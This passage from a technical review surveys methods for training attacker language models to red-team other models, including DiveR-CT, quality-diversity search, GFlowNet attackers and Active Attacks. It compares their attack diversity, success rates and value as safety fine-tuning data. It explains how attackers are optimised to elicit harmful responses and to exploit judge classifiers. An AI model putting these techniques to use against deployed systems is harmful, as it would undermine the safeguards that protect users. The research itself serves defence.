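$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D(x)+\lambda\,(R(y)-\tau)\big]$$

The constraint automatically adjusts $\lambda$, the weight on success, raising it when the average score is below $\tau$ and lowering it when the average is above $\tau$, so that variety counts for more. For any fixed $\lambda$, the objective is the same kind of weighted sum that Hong and colleagues used, so a higher-scoring prompt still gets a higher reward, even among attacks that score above $\tau$.

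Zhao and colleagues also changed the embedding reward. Hong and colleagues' version averages a prompt's similarity to all earlier prompts, so repetition lowers the reward less as the history grows. Suppose a prompt has an average similarity of 0.2 to 100,000 earlier prompts. Ten more copies of it raise that average by only 0.00008, so the attacker can keep repeating the prompt with almost no loss of reward. DiveR-CT instead averages over the 16 most similar past prompts. If those had a similarity of 0.5, ten copies would raise the average to 0.81.

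The main experiment used a small GPT-2 model, fine-tuned to follow instructions, as both attacker and target. Diversity is easier to achieve at lower success rates, so Zhao and colleagues compared the methods at matched rates. In the table, higher values mean more diversity.

| Attacker | Attack success rate (%) | Self-BLEU diversity | Mean cosine distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and KL penalty only | 88.5 | 0.037 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
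| Curiosity, judge weight 1.0 | 86.8 | 0.570 | 0.360 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 86.9 | 0.746 | 0.378 | 0.110 |
| Curiosity, judge weight 0.4 | 69.2 | 0.802 | 0.363 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 68.6 | 0.834 | 0.391 | 0.123 |
| Curiosity, judge weight 0.3 | 44.4 | 0.829 | 0.355 | 0.083 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 48.5 | 0.843 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

The Vendi score is an effective number of distinct prompts, calculated from the entropy of a similarity matrix's eigenvalues. It cannot be below 1, but Zhao and colleagues report scores below 1, so they must have rescaled it. If they divided by their sample size of 1,000, the first three rows correspond to about 10, 76 and 110 distinct prompts.

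Moving from reward-only training to novelty rewards makes a much larger difference than moving from novelty rewards to DiveR-CT. Some of the smaller differences, such as that between mean cosine distances of 0.360 and 0.378, are within the reported error over three runs. However, DiveR-CT's success rate followed its threshold closely, whereas the curiosity method needed trial and error to reach a chosen rate.

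In an ablation with constraints but the old embedding reward, DiveR-CT had a success rate of 69.2 per cent and a Vendi score of 0.117, compared with 0.084 for the curiosity method at the same success rate. Most of the gain in Vendi score therefore came without the nearest-neighbour reward. On Self-BLEU, this version was no better than the curiosity method.

### Safety fine-tuning on the more varied attacks

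Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the extra variety helps a defender. They kept the successful attacks from each method, paired each attack with one of 50 stock refusals, and mixed these pairs with twice as many ordinary instructions and answers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the GPT-2 target on each mixture and tested the copies on three outside collections of harmful prompts. The copy trained on DiveR-CT attacks was the most robust, followed by the copies trained on curiosity-driven attacks and reward-only attacks, in that order. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning benchmarks mostly held up.

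This is direct evidence that varied attacks make better training data, and because the mixing ratio was fixed, it is unlikely that one method did better by supplying more examples. But the evidence comes from a very small model with little earlier safety training, and from existing prompts that did not adapt to the retrained target. The general benchmarks are also a weak test of over-refusal, which matters because some of the supposed attacks were harmless. One published success of the curiosity method is a question about whether cows are unethical, and training a target to refuse such questions would make it less useful as well as safer.

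The judge was even less reliable on models that already refuse. When Zhao and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the curiosity method's success rate fell sharply at its default settings, while DiveR-CT kept a higher rate and more diversity. But the judge was the same classifier that had produced Hong and colleagues' doubtful successes on Llama 2, and in one example it gave a toxicity score of 79 per cent to a refusal to define an insult. Some of the diversity found on these models may therefore come from different ways of misleading the judge.

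Changing the judge also changed which attacks were found. A diversity reward cannot make up for a judge that does not detect a category of harm. With Llama Guard 2, a newer safety classifier that covers more kinds of harm, DiveR-CT generated attacks related to cybersecurity, which neither of the other methods did.

### Varied goals instead of varied wording

In December 2024, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI published *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. In their method, a language model first generates a varied list of goals, with a separate test of success for each. The attacker then makes several attempts at a goal and earns reward for succeeding and for differing from its earlier attempts.

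The attacker does not choose its goals, so no entropy bonus is needed to keep them varied. If $Z$ is now the goal in the earlier decomposition $H(X)=H(Z)+H(X\mid Z)$, sampling goals evenly fixes $H(Z)$ before training begins. An attacker that repeated one prompt for every goal would fail most of the tests, so the reward already discourages that kind of collapse. The attacker could still settle on one technique within a goal, so the reward for differing from earlier attempts is also needed.

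Beutel and colleagues applied the method to harmful requests and to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page divert a model from its task. They reported attacks that were effective and considerably more varied than those of earlier methods. They did not retrain a target model on these attacks.

### Searching for one good attack of every kind

Quality-diversity search, which comes from evolutionary computing, preserves variety through the way it stores attacks. It divides the possible attacks into a grid and keeps the best one found for each cell. It compares a new attack only with the one stored in the same cell, so a strong attack cannot replace a weaker one in another cell.

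Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies this idea to prompts. Its grid combines kinds of harm with styles of attack, such as role play or slang. A language model rewrites stored prompts to suit other cells, and a judge decides whether each new version should replace the prompt already in that cell. Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned target models on the results and reported that the models became significantly safer without losing general ability. This shows that the prompts are useful training data, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from their variety. Zhao and colleagues object that the method depends on people to design the grid and supply the first prompts.

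Wang and colleagues brought the grid into the training of attacker models in June 2025. Their method, Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming, uses 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, or 154 cells. In each training step, an attacker receives a category $c$ and a style $s$ and earns

$$r(c,s,x)=\mathbb{E}_y\big[p(c\mid x,y)\,p(s\mid x)\,r(x,y)\big]$$

where the two probabilities come from automatic labellers and $r(x,y)$ is the judge's score. An attack that scores 0.9 for harm but has only a 10 per cent probability of being in the requested style can earn at most 0.09. Four attackers divide the styles among themselves, and every 400 steps the method reassigns styles according to what each attacker generates most.

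The table gives the share of cells each method filled, followed by the sum of the best harm scores over all cells, which cannot exceed 154.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned attacker before reinforcement learning | 60%; 52.2 | 69%; 51.9 | 73%; 80.0 |
| Reward-only reinforcement learning | 58%; 64.2 | 58%; 63.9 | 68%; 81.2 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 40%; 32.1 | 66%; 53.2 | 46%; 60.0 |
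| GFlowNet | 74%; 80.2 | 75%; 77.0 | 80%; 101.3 |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 96%; 102.2 | 98%; 93.9 | 98%; 130.2 |

A generative flow network (GFlowNet) trains an attacker to sample prompts in proportion to their reward. Wang and colleagues used one as the learning algorithm inside their own method. Reward-only training raised the total score on every target but filled fewer cells than the fine-tuned attacker. This is mode collapse again, measured by strategy and type of harm instead of wording. On Llama, the average score per filled cell was about 0.7 for reward-only training, the GFlowNet and the new method, so the gain came from filling more cells, not from stronger attacks.

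The attackers' initial fine-tuning included an entropy term, although the grid search itself optimises no entropy or divergence. On Llama, the term raised the total score from 43.2 with ordinary fine-tuning to 52.2, and asking the attacker for particular categories and styles raised it to 64.0 before any reinforcement learning.

Wang and colleagues' method has an advantage in this comparison because it trains for the labels that define the score. To partly address this, they had a different language model relabel the attack styles, and their method still led, scoring 96.2 on Llama against 71.7 for the GFlowNet. However, both labellers used the same list of 11 styles, so a style missing from the list would not add to the total. Prompts generated against Gemma-2-9B transferred better to larger models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Chat, than those of the other methods. The study measures only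 attacks on existing models, so it does not show whether filling more cells produces a better defence.

A search can also group prompts as it runs, without a grid. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, sort prompts into "species" by similarity and use the species to choose which prompts to rewrite. They compared two measures of similarity, the distance between embeddings and a classifier's estimate of whether two prompts imply each other. They combined each measure with two grouping rules, one that compares a prompt with the best member of a species and one that links prompts through chains of close neighbours.

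After 2,000 evaluations, the chain rule had produced a median of 55 species with embeddings and two with the implication classifier, but both versions reached a median harm score of 0.80 over their 50 best prompts. The best-member rule produced a median of 89 species with embeddings and 60.5 with the classifier, with harm scores of 0.69 and 0.63. Shelar and Desell ran each version ten times, and their intervals for the differences between the two rules include zero, so the results don't establish which rule scores higher. They do show that a search can keep many species without finding stronger attacks.

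More species did not reliably mean more varied attacks either. The semantic diversity of the 50 best prompts declined during the search in every version. This is partly because the chain rule can group prompts that have little in common. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three may end up in one species. In a preliminary test on 3,139 prompts, 81 per cent of the prompts assigned to a species were off its topic when the chain rule used the implication classifier, compared with 2 per cent when it used embeddings. The number of species therefore depends on the choice of similarity measure as much as the number of clusters does. Shelar and Desell kept the target, Llama-3.1-8B, fixed and did not test whether any of the resulting collections would have made it harder to attack.

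## Sampling attacks in proportion to their reward (2024–2026)

In May 2024, three months after the first curiosity-driven attacker, Lee and colleagues trained their attacker model as a GFlowNet, which learns to generate each prompt with a probability proportional to that prompt's reward rather than to maximise reward. Kwon and colleagues published a more stable version, Stable-GFlowNet, in 2026. Both groups fine-tuned small target models on the resulting attacks, and those models then resisted nearly every attack in the tests. However, many of the rival attacks were too repetitive to challenge any defence.

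### How proportional sampling builds in entropy

If three families of attack earn rewards of 8, 1 and 1, an attacker that samples in proportion to reward uses them for 80, 10 and 10 per cent of its prompts, while a pure maximiser always uses the first. From 1,024 prompts, a defender would get about 100 examples of each weaker family from the proportional attacker and none from the maximiser.

Let $R(x)$ be the reward for prompt $x$ and $Z$ the sum of the rewards over all prompts, so that $R/Z$ is the distribution the attacker should match. The KL divergence of an attacker $p$ from that distribution is

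$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,R/Z)=-H(p)-\mathbb{E}_{p}[\log R(x)]+\log Z$$

The last term does not depend on the attacker, so minimising the divergence means maximising the sum of entropy and expected log reward. The table compares three attackers in the example, in nats.

| Attacker | Share of each family (%) | Entropy | Expected log reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 80, 10, 10 | 0.64 | 1.66 | 2.30 |
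| Pure maximiser | 100, 0, 0 | 0 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Even | 33, 33, 33 | 1.10 | 0.69 | 1.79 |

Lee and colleagues note that, for text, GFlowNets are equivalent to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds an entropy bonus to the reward. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) also links GFlowNets to the KL penalty. It uses the reward $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$, which makes the GFlowNet's target distribution $p^{*}$, the optimum of the standard penalised objective.

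In that case only the training method differs. Bartoldson and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement learning is prone to collapse because it minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^{*})$ using fresh samples from the attacker. That divergence is an average over the attacker's prompts, so a family of prompts the attacker never generates contributes nothing to it.

### The tempered reward

Lee and colleagues' reward has two factors. If $s(x,y)$ is the judge's score for response $y$, then

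$$R(x)=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}[\log s(x,y)]\Big)\cdot p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

The first factor rewards harmful responses, and the second rewards natural language. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control how sharply each factor separates high-scoring prompts from low-scoring ones. Lee and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 and $\gamma$ to 1.0 and averaged over five responses per prompt.

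At these settings, the attacker is far from sampling in proportion to the judge's score. Averaging the logarithms gives the geometric mean of the scores, and dividing by 0.1 raises it to the tenth power. If three equally natural families scored 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, each of the weaker two would account for less than one prompt in a billion. The tempering also penalizes unreliable attacks. If a prompt's five responses score 0.95 four times and 0.01 once, its reward is about 9,000 times smaller than that of a prompt that scores 0.95 every time, even though someone who can retry would find it nearly as useful.

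### Trajectory balance

To train the attacker, Lee and colleagues used the trajectory-balance loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\big(\log Z_\theta+\log p_\theta(x)-\log R(x)\big)^2$$

where $Z_\theta$ is a number that the attacker learns along with its other parameters as an estimate of $Z$. The loss is zero for every prompt when $p_\theta=R/Z$. In the example with rewards of 8, 1 and 1, $Z$ is 10. If the attacker used the second family for only 2 per cent of its prompts, the bracket would be $\log(10\times 0.02/1)$, or −1.61, and training on that family would raise its share.

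*Trajectory balance* (2022) introduced the loss to improve on earlier GFlowNet losses, which enforced balance one step at a time, so a high reward at the end of a sequence could take many updates to influence the first choices. The new loss compares the whole sequence with its reward and gives the early choices credit at once, but updates based on long sequences tend to be noisier.

On fresh samples, this loss makes the same average update as direct minimisation of the divergence, apart from a factor of two:

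$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(x)\big]=2\,\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,R/Z)$$

On average, then, the loss itself prevents collapse no better than entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, but it also works on prompts from other sources. Lee and colleagues took some training prompts from a store of earlier ones and sampled the rest from the attacker, often at a random temperature between 0.5 and 2. A rare success in the store can keep producing updates after the attacker has almost stopped generating it, whereas reward-only training would soon lose it.

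### The second stage

The first stage was difficult to tune. In one example, three prompts received almost the same score from the judge, but their log-probabilities under the reference model were −83, −88 and −26. The third prompt's reward was therefore more than $e^{50}$ times that of either of the others, mainly because it was short and plainly worded. When Lee and colleagues varied $\beta$ between 0.01 and 1, the attacker either succeeded often with similar prompts or generated varied prompts that rarely worked.

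They therefore added a second stage, keeping every prompt from the first stage that passed thresholds for harm and naturalness. They then went back to the original attacker and trained it to make the stored prompts as likely as possible (maximum-likelihood training). Apart from a constant, the loss is the KL divergence in the opposite order, of the stored set from the attacker. That divergence is large if the attacker gives a stored prompt very little probability, so the loss penalizes the attacker for dropping a family.

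The final attacker no longer samples in proportion to reward, because every stored prompt counts equally, however far above the thresholds it scored. This is close to the argument behind DiveR-CT that harmfulness beyond some point is of little use to a defender.

The second stage raised the success rate against Gemma-2b-it from 11.57 to 85.16 per cent. For a Llama 2 target, it took about two hours, compared with almost 42 for the first stage. Lee and colleagues also tried collecting the prompts with PPO and novelty rewards instead of a GFlowNet. Against Llama 2, the GFlowNet found 9,021 prompts that passed the thresholds, and PPO found none. The first-stage search was therefore important, but this test does not separate the effect of proportional sampling from the effects of the stored prompts and random temperatures.

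In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, the Turkish group of Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) reproduced the attacking half of the method on newer models. They trained a Qwen3 attacker with 1.7 billion parameters against Gemma 3 with four billion. Fine-tuning on existing harmful prompts gave a success rate of 8 per cent, and adding both stages raised it to 79 per cent. The prompts also became more varied, with their mean cosine similarity falling from 0.62 to 0.54.

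When Ozcam and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 instead of Qwen3Guard as the judge, their attacks were less successful but more varied in English, and more successful but less varied in Turkish. They did not retrain the target on any of the attacks.

### Transfer to other targets

If an attacker finds weaknesses that many models share, its prompts should also work on models it has never attacked. Lee and colleagues trained copies of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to attack Gemma-2b-it, then sampled 1,024 prompts from each and tried them on ten other models. One baseline used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, with only the judge's reward and a KL penalty. The table shows success rates in per cent for Gemma-2b-it and four of the other models.

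| Attacker | Gemma-2b-it (training target) | Gemma-1.1-2b-it | Llama-2-7b-chat | Llama-3-8b-instruct | Mistral-7b-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 98.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 90.81 |
| PPO with novelty rewards | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GFlowNet, first stage | 11.57 | 12.28 | 5.15 | 6.20 | 43.64 |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85.16 | 77.16 | 27.39 | 29.98 | 66.63 |

The REINFORCE attacker generated almost the same prompt every time, so its row mostly shows how one prompt performed on each model. That prompt worked on Mistral but failed on the next version of the model the attacker was trained against. The two-stage attacker had some success on every model. In a separate test, 65 per cent of the prompts from an attacker trained on Llama-2-7b-chat succeeded against GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship model.

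Many of the successful attacks published are undisguised requests on borderline subjects, such as growing cannabis. They show what a target fails to refuse, which is not quite the same as how to get past its refusals. Lee and colleagues name jailbreaking as a direction for future work.

### The cross-attack test on Gemma

Lee and colleagues' cross-attack test used 1,024 prompts from each of six methods. These were the four attackers above, one attacker fine-tuned on public collections of harmful prompts, and one that saw five examples from those collections before writing each attack. The table gives success rates in per cent and leaves out the copy trained on PPO prompts, none of which had worked on the original target.

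| Attacks used for safety fine-tuning | Five-example attacks | GFlowNet, first stage | GFlowNet, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on public prompts | 18.50 | 11.93 | 92.27 |
| Five-example | 15.18 | 10.82 | 82.50 |
| REINFORCE | 17.21 | 11.09 | 81.09 |
| GFlowNet, first stage | 17.68 | 11.13 | 88.07 |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 1.68 | 0.74 | 3.75 |

Only training on the two-stage attacks changed the two-stage attacker's success rate much. The rate was 85.16 per cent before fine-tuning and between 81 and 92 per cent after training on the other sets in the table.

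Lee and colleagues conclude that training on the two-stage set makes a target robust to attacks from other reinforcement learning methods, but the REINFORCE and PPO attacks could not test this. Both had a success rate of zero on every fine-tuned copy of the target, regardless of the training prompts. The PPO attacks had never worked, and any fine-tuning was enough to block the single REINFORCE prompt. The first-stage GFlowNet attacks did test the defence, but they came from the same search that supplied the two-stage attacker's training prompts. The fall in the success rate of five-example attacks, from at least 15 per cent in the other rows to 1.68 per cent, is better evidence of generalisation, although those attacks imitate public prompts that the researchers had also used to prepare the GFlowNet attacker.

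At the success rates above, the two-stage set also contained more working attacks than the first-stage set, about 870 compared with about 120. Training on the first-stage set did not protect the target even against first-stage attacks, which suggests that training on refusals has little effect when the model already refuses most of the prompts. REINFORCE is the fairer comparison because its set contained about 1,000 working attacks, but these were nearly all the same, and training on them gave almost no protection against other methods. A defender therefore seems to need attacks that work and differ from one another. The test does not show how much a moderate increase in variety would help.

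### Stable-GFlowNet

Kwon and colleagues traced much of the remaining collapse to $Z_\theta$, which is difficult to estimate when the number of possible prompts is enormous. Their loss compares two prompts instead. Let $f(x)=\log p_\theta(x)-\log R(x)$, which they call the log-flow error. For a pair of prompts the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x_1,x_2)=\big(f(x_1)-f(x_2)\big)^2$$

Since $\log Z$ would be the same for both prompts, it cancels. For two independent samples from the attacker, expanding the square gives an average loss of

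$$2\,\mathbb{E}[f^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}[f]^2=2\operatorname{Var}(f)$$

The variance is zero only when $f$ is the same constant $C$ for every prompt, so that $p_\theta(x)=e^{C}R(x)$. Because probabilities add up to one, $e^{C}=1/Z$. The best attacker is therefore the same as under trajectory balance.

This proof covers an attacker whose loss is exactly zero, but a low loss doesn't guarantee that an attacker is close to sampling in proportion to reward. Suppose three families of attacks have rewards of 8, 1 and 1. An attacker that uses them 60, 20 and 20 per cent of the time has an average loss of 0.46. An attacker that has nearly collapsed onto the first family, using them 99.8, 0.1 and 0.1 per cent of the time, has a loss of only 0.09, because it rarely samples the two families where its error is largest. Kwon and colleagues also train on stored successful attacks, which can bring those families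 back into the loss calculation.

Kwon and colleagues added two filters. The first deals with noise in the reward, since the same prompt can draw different responses and scores. It ignores any pair of prompts whose log rewards differ by less than a threshold of 0.5, so training would skip a pair with scores of 0.8 and 0.9 but use one with scores of 0.4 and 0.9. They prove that this leaves the best attacker unchanged as long as the remaining comparisons link all prompts, directly or through others.

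The second filter removes gibberish, to which the judge often gives scores of 0.2 or 0.3. Proportional sampling makes this worse because there are so many nonsensical strings. If a million of them score 0.2 for every fluent prompt that scores 0.9, an attacker that sampled exactly in proportion to reward would generate a fluent prompt about once in 220,000 attempts. The filter averages the log-probabilities of a prompt's seven least likely tokens under the reference model and withholds the reward if the average is too low. It replaces the factor $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}$, so a readable prompt no longer loses reward for being unusual.

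In the main experiment, the attacker and the target were both versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. Stable-GFlowNet found an average of 134 unique attacks in 1,024 prompts, compared with 17.67 for the earlier GFlowNet and 3 for PPO. Each cluster of similar successful attacks counted as one unique attack. All three methods succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, so the success rate does not explain the difference. The earlier GFlowNet used trajectory balance and stored prompts, so Kwon and colleagues appear to have left out the second stage that was so important in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

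### Where the extra variety came from

According to the ablations, much of the gain comes from the gibberish filter. This table shows the number of unique attacks for each reward and loss before the noise filter was added.

| Reward | Trajectory balance | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score alone | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplied by the reference probability | 14 | 20 |
| With a minimum total log-probability | 65 | 78 |
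| With the least-likely-token filter | 67 | 108 |

Under the old loss, replacing the reference probability with either kind of cut-off raised the count from 14 to at least 65. With the token filter, the pairwise loss raised it from 67 to 108, and the noise filter raised it again to 121.

The gain does not depend on comparing pairs. Kwon and colleagues also tried measuring each prompt's error against the batch average, and found 106 unique attacks. The two losses are the same up to a factor of two, because the average squared difference over all pairs in a batch is twice the variance within it. Yet the two versions had success rates of 91.4 and 82.9 per cent. Apart from any effect of the factor of two on step size, that gap must be due to chance, which makes the smaller differences in the ablations hard to interpret. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their pairwise loss alone does no better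 than simple batch baselines, and say it is valuable because it makes the noise filter possible.

Bartoldson and colleagues had already used the batch-average version for red-teaming in 2025, in a system where several processors generate prompts while another trains the attacker. With GPT-2 models, their attackers succeeded about as often as Lee and colleagues' first-stage GFlowNet, but mean cosine distance fell from 0.65 to between 0.42 and 0.49. With a larger attacker and target, the distance rose slightly, from 0.32 to between 0.35 and 0.37. The main gain was speed, since the system ran around seven times faster with several processors. Removing $Z_\theta$ did not reliably make attacks more varied in this system, although other parts of the training had changed too.

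Stable-GFlowNet's variety is less clear on other measures. Its attacks had a mean cosine distance of 0.48, above the earlier GFlowNet's 0.33 but well below the 0.80 of Jailbreak-R1, whose attacks rarely succeeded. By the judge's labels, successful attacks from Stable-GFlowNet and Jailbreak-R1 each covered seven categories of harm, while those from the earlier GFlowNet covered four. Yun and colleagues, who retrain the target while the attacker searches, also found that attackers trained against a fixed target had trouble covering different categories.

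All six example prompts that Kwon and colleagues publish from their final attacker are requests for a catchy slogan, name or title for a disreputable business or campaign. Six examples may not be representative of 1,024, but they suggest that some of the clusters differ more in topic than in strategy.

### Stable-GFlowNet's cross-attack test

Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the target on the attacks from each of four methods. Jailbreak-R1 differs most from the other methods. It has eight billion parameters, learned to attack eight models, and reasons before writing long scenarios. Kwon and colleagues used the published version without training it on their target. The table gives success rates in per cent, with attacks in rows and training sets in columns.

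| Attack | No fine-tuning | GFlowNet set | Jailbreak-R1 set | Rainbow Teaming set | Stable-GFlowNet set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 93.75 | 4.69 | 19.86 | 64.13 | 0.03 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.36 | 2.96 | 0.26 | 4.82 | 0.55 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.11 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 1.76 | 0.23 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.55 | 22.53 | 56.25 | 83.24 | 0.75 |

Stable-GFlowNet's attacks still succeeded 22.53 per cent of the time against a model that had been safety fine-tuned on the earlier GFlowNet's attacks. When the model was instead fine-tuned on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks, the earlier GFlowNet's succeeded 0.03 per cent of the time. Both sets contained about 950 working attacks, so a difference in number can't explain this asymmetry, as it might have in Lee and colleagues' test. The asymmetry is good evidence that Stable-GFlowNet's more varied set covered most of what the earlier GFlowNet's set contained,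 as well as other attacks. But this evidence is limited, because the two methods share a starting model, a judge and a kind of objective, and the earlier GFlowNet's attacks fell into fewer than 20 clusters.

Jailbreak-R1 is a better test of generalisation because its attacks are varied and come from a different training process. Training the target on the Stable-GFlowNet set reduced Jailbreak-R1's successes from about 75 in 1,024 to about six, while training on the GFlowNet set reduced them to about 30. These numbers are small, and Jailbreak-R1 was a weak attacker on this target even before this training.

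Its weakness also made it a poor source of training data. Kwon and colleagues duplicated its attacks until they had roughly 900, about as many as in the other sets. If they duplicated only the successful attacks, each appeared about twelve times. Stable-GFlowNet's 56.25 per cent success rate against the model trained on this set may therefore reflect how few distinct working attacks the set contained as much as how little they varied.

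The Rainbow Teaming figures are also uncertain. An appendix lists only 38 successful prompts in one sample of the method's attacks. That is under 4 per cent of the sample, which is hard to reconcile with the 66.11 per cent in the main results.

### From the cross-attack tests to robustness

Llama Guard 3 supplied the reward and scored the results, so some of the measured successes could be classification errors. Lee and colleagues found such errors when they trained their attacker with an older hate speech classifier. The attacker learned prompts that Llama 2 refused, but the classifier still gave four of those refusals scores between 0.72 and 0.96. Sampling in proportion to reward does not prevent this, because the attacker samples prompts that exploit the classifier's errors as well as prompts that make the target model respond harmfully.

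Kwon and colleagues partly addressed this by rescoring the attacks on the original target with Google's ShieldGemma classifier. With the new judge, Stable-GFlowNet's success rate was 93.6 per cent, and it still had 107 unique attacks, so those attacks evidently do not depend on one judge's quirks. They did not rescore the attacks on the fine-tuned targets, so the rescoring does not independently measure the defence.

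Both groups fine-tuned only small targets, with about two billion parameters or fewer. Kwon and colleagues also tried their attacks on larger models, including OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B. They list a success rate of 0.51 under a heading in per cent, but 0.51 per cent of 1,024 prompts is only about five successes, and they report 90 unique attacks. The figure is probably a fraction, which would mean that about half the prompts worked. The attacks can therefore transfer to a larger model, but nobody has shown that fine-tuning on them protects a larger model equally well.

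The refusals may account for some of the protection. In their main text, Kwon and colleagues describe pairing every attack with a standard refusal sentence, but in their appendix they report that a Gemma model wrote the refusals. If they used one fixed sentence, the target could lower every success rate by learning to produce it whenever a request looked roughly like the training prompts. Lee and colleagues had the target write its own refusals, but their fine-tuning set contained no harmless requests either, so nothing in it taught the target when not to refuse.

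Neither group tested for over-refusal. Kwon and colleagues report that accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 60.4 per cent before training on Stable-GFlowNet attacks and 60.2 per cent after. Lee and colleagues found similarly small changes on six benchmarks. On one of these, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model scored below 1 per cent, so its score could hardly fall. As with DiveR-CT, general benchmarks like these are a weak test of over-refusal. For Stable-GFlowNet, a more direct check would be whether the fine-tuned target refuses to write a catchy slogan for a bakery.

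## Training the attacker against a target that keeps learning (2023–2026)

The attackers described so far trained against a fixed target, so an attack that worked once kept earning reward. If the target learns to refuse that attack, the reward falls and the attacker has to find a different one. Since 2023, several groups have trained the two models in turn or together, partly hoping to keep the attacks varied. The results conflict. Active Attacks, a method that retrains the target thoroughly and restarts the attacker each time, found more varied attacks than a GFlowNet alone. In a 2026 experiment that updated both models in small alternating steps, the attacks still became less varied.

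### A game between two populations

*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats red-teaming as a game in which the attacker gains whatever the target loses. The two models converse over several turns, and a judge scores each response for toxicity. Ma and colleagues describe an attacker that, facing a fixed target, asked about stealing in 54.7 per cent of its prompts and about killing in another 23.1 per cent.

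Their method keeps a growing population of attackers and another of targets. Each round, it trains a new attacker with PPO against a mixture of the existing targets, and a new target against a mixture of the existing attackers. It then scores every attacker against every target and computes new mixtures that neither side could improve on by much. Training against a population helps prevent cycles. If each target trained only against the latest attacker, it could learn to block family B while forgetting how to block family A, and the next attacker could return to A.

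A new attacker also earns a bonus for differing from the earlier ones. Let $\zeta_i$ be a vector that summarises the meaning of everything attacker $i$ has written, and let $D$ be a distance between two such vectors. The new attacker $\pi$ maximises

$$U(\pi)+\tau\sum_{i}\sum_{j}D(\zeta_i,\zeta_j)$$

where $U$ is its score in the game, $\tau$ sets the weight of the bonus, and the sums run over the whole population, including the new attacker. The bonus rewards variety between attackers, not within one. Two attackers that each repeat a single prompt can earn a large bonus if the two prompts are far apart in meaning, and a defender would then need many attackers to collect many kinds of attack.

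Ma and colleagues prove that the procedure approaches a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. The proof requires $\tau$ to shrink to zero over time, so the bonus helps the search without changing where it ends. They trained three-billion-parameter models and report that training both sides produced stronger attackers and safer targets than training only one.

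### Active Attacks

Yun and colleagues published a simpler procedure in September 2025. It has five steps:

1. Train the attacker as a GFlowNet for 1,000 steps, and add every prompt that scores above a threshold to a pool.
2. Instruct the target to refuse the pooled prompts, and fine-tune it on those refusals.
3. Reset the attacker to its starting weights and empty the store of prompts it was learning from.
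4. Repeat the cycle until five attackers have trained, with four rounds of safety fine-tuning between them.
5. Train a final attacker to reproduce the whole pool, and use 1,024 of its prompts for the final safety fine-tuning.

The second step lowers the reward for the kinds of prompts the attacker has already tried. In the earlier three-family example at $\beta=0.1$, the optimal attacker almost never used family C, whose average reward was 0.2. Suppose safety fine-tuning cuts the rewards of A and B to 0.05 but leaves C's unchanged. The optimal attacker now uses C for 69 per cent of its prompts. In a sample of 1,024 prompts, about 710 would come from family C, and about 140 of those would succeed.

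The reset matters because an attacker that has specialised in families A and B rarely generates anything else, so it would be slow to find prompts from C, which now earn higher rewards. Emptying the store also removes prompts whose recorded rewards are out of date. The pool keeps what each attacker found, so the final fine-tuning covers every round, not just the latest.

The repeated safety fine-tuning adds little computation. With the smallest target, it added 1 hour and 18 minutes, or about 6 per cent, to the 22 hours and 34 minutes of GFlowNet training.

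### What the defence rates measure

Yun and colleagues tested four target models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned copies of each on attacks from different methods and measured the defence rate, the share of attack prompts that failed to draw a harmful response. The table shows averages over the four targets, and the first column includes the reported spread over three runs.

| Attacks used for safety fine-tuning | All six attack sets (%) | GFlowNet attacks (%) | Active Attacks (%) |
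|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.59 ± 2.76 | 3.45 | 11.25 |
| REINFORCE | 81.48 ± 3.11 | 62.85 | 45.04 |
| PPO with novelty reward | 82.86 ± 2.86 | 60.83 | 51.47 |
| GFlowNet | 91.00 ± 2.81 | 97.89 | 71.86 |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 99.71 ± 0.11 | 99.76 | 99.56 |

REINFORCE and PPO with a novelty reward differ by 1.4 percentage points, which is within the spread. On this measure, the novelty reward had no detectable effect on the defence.

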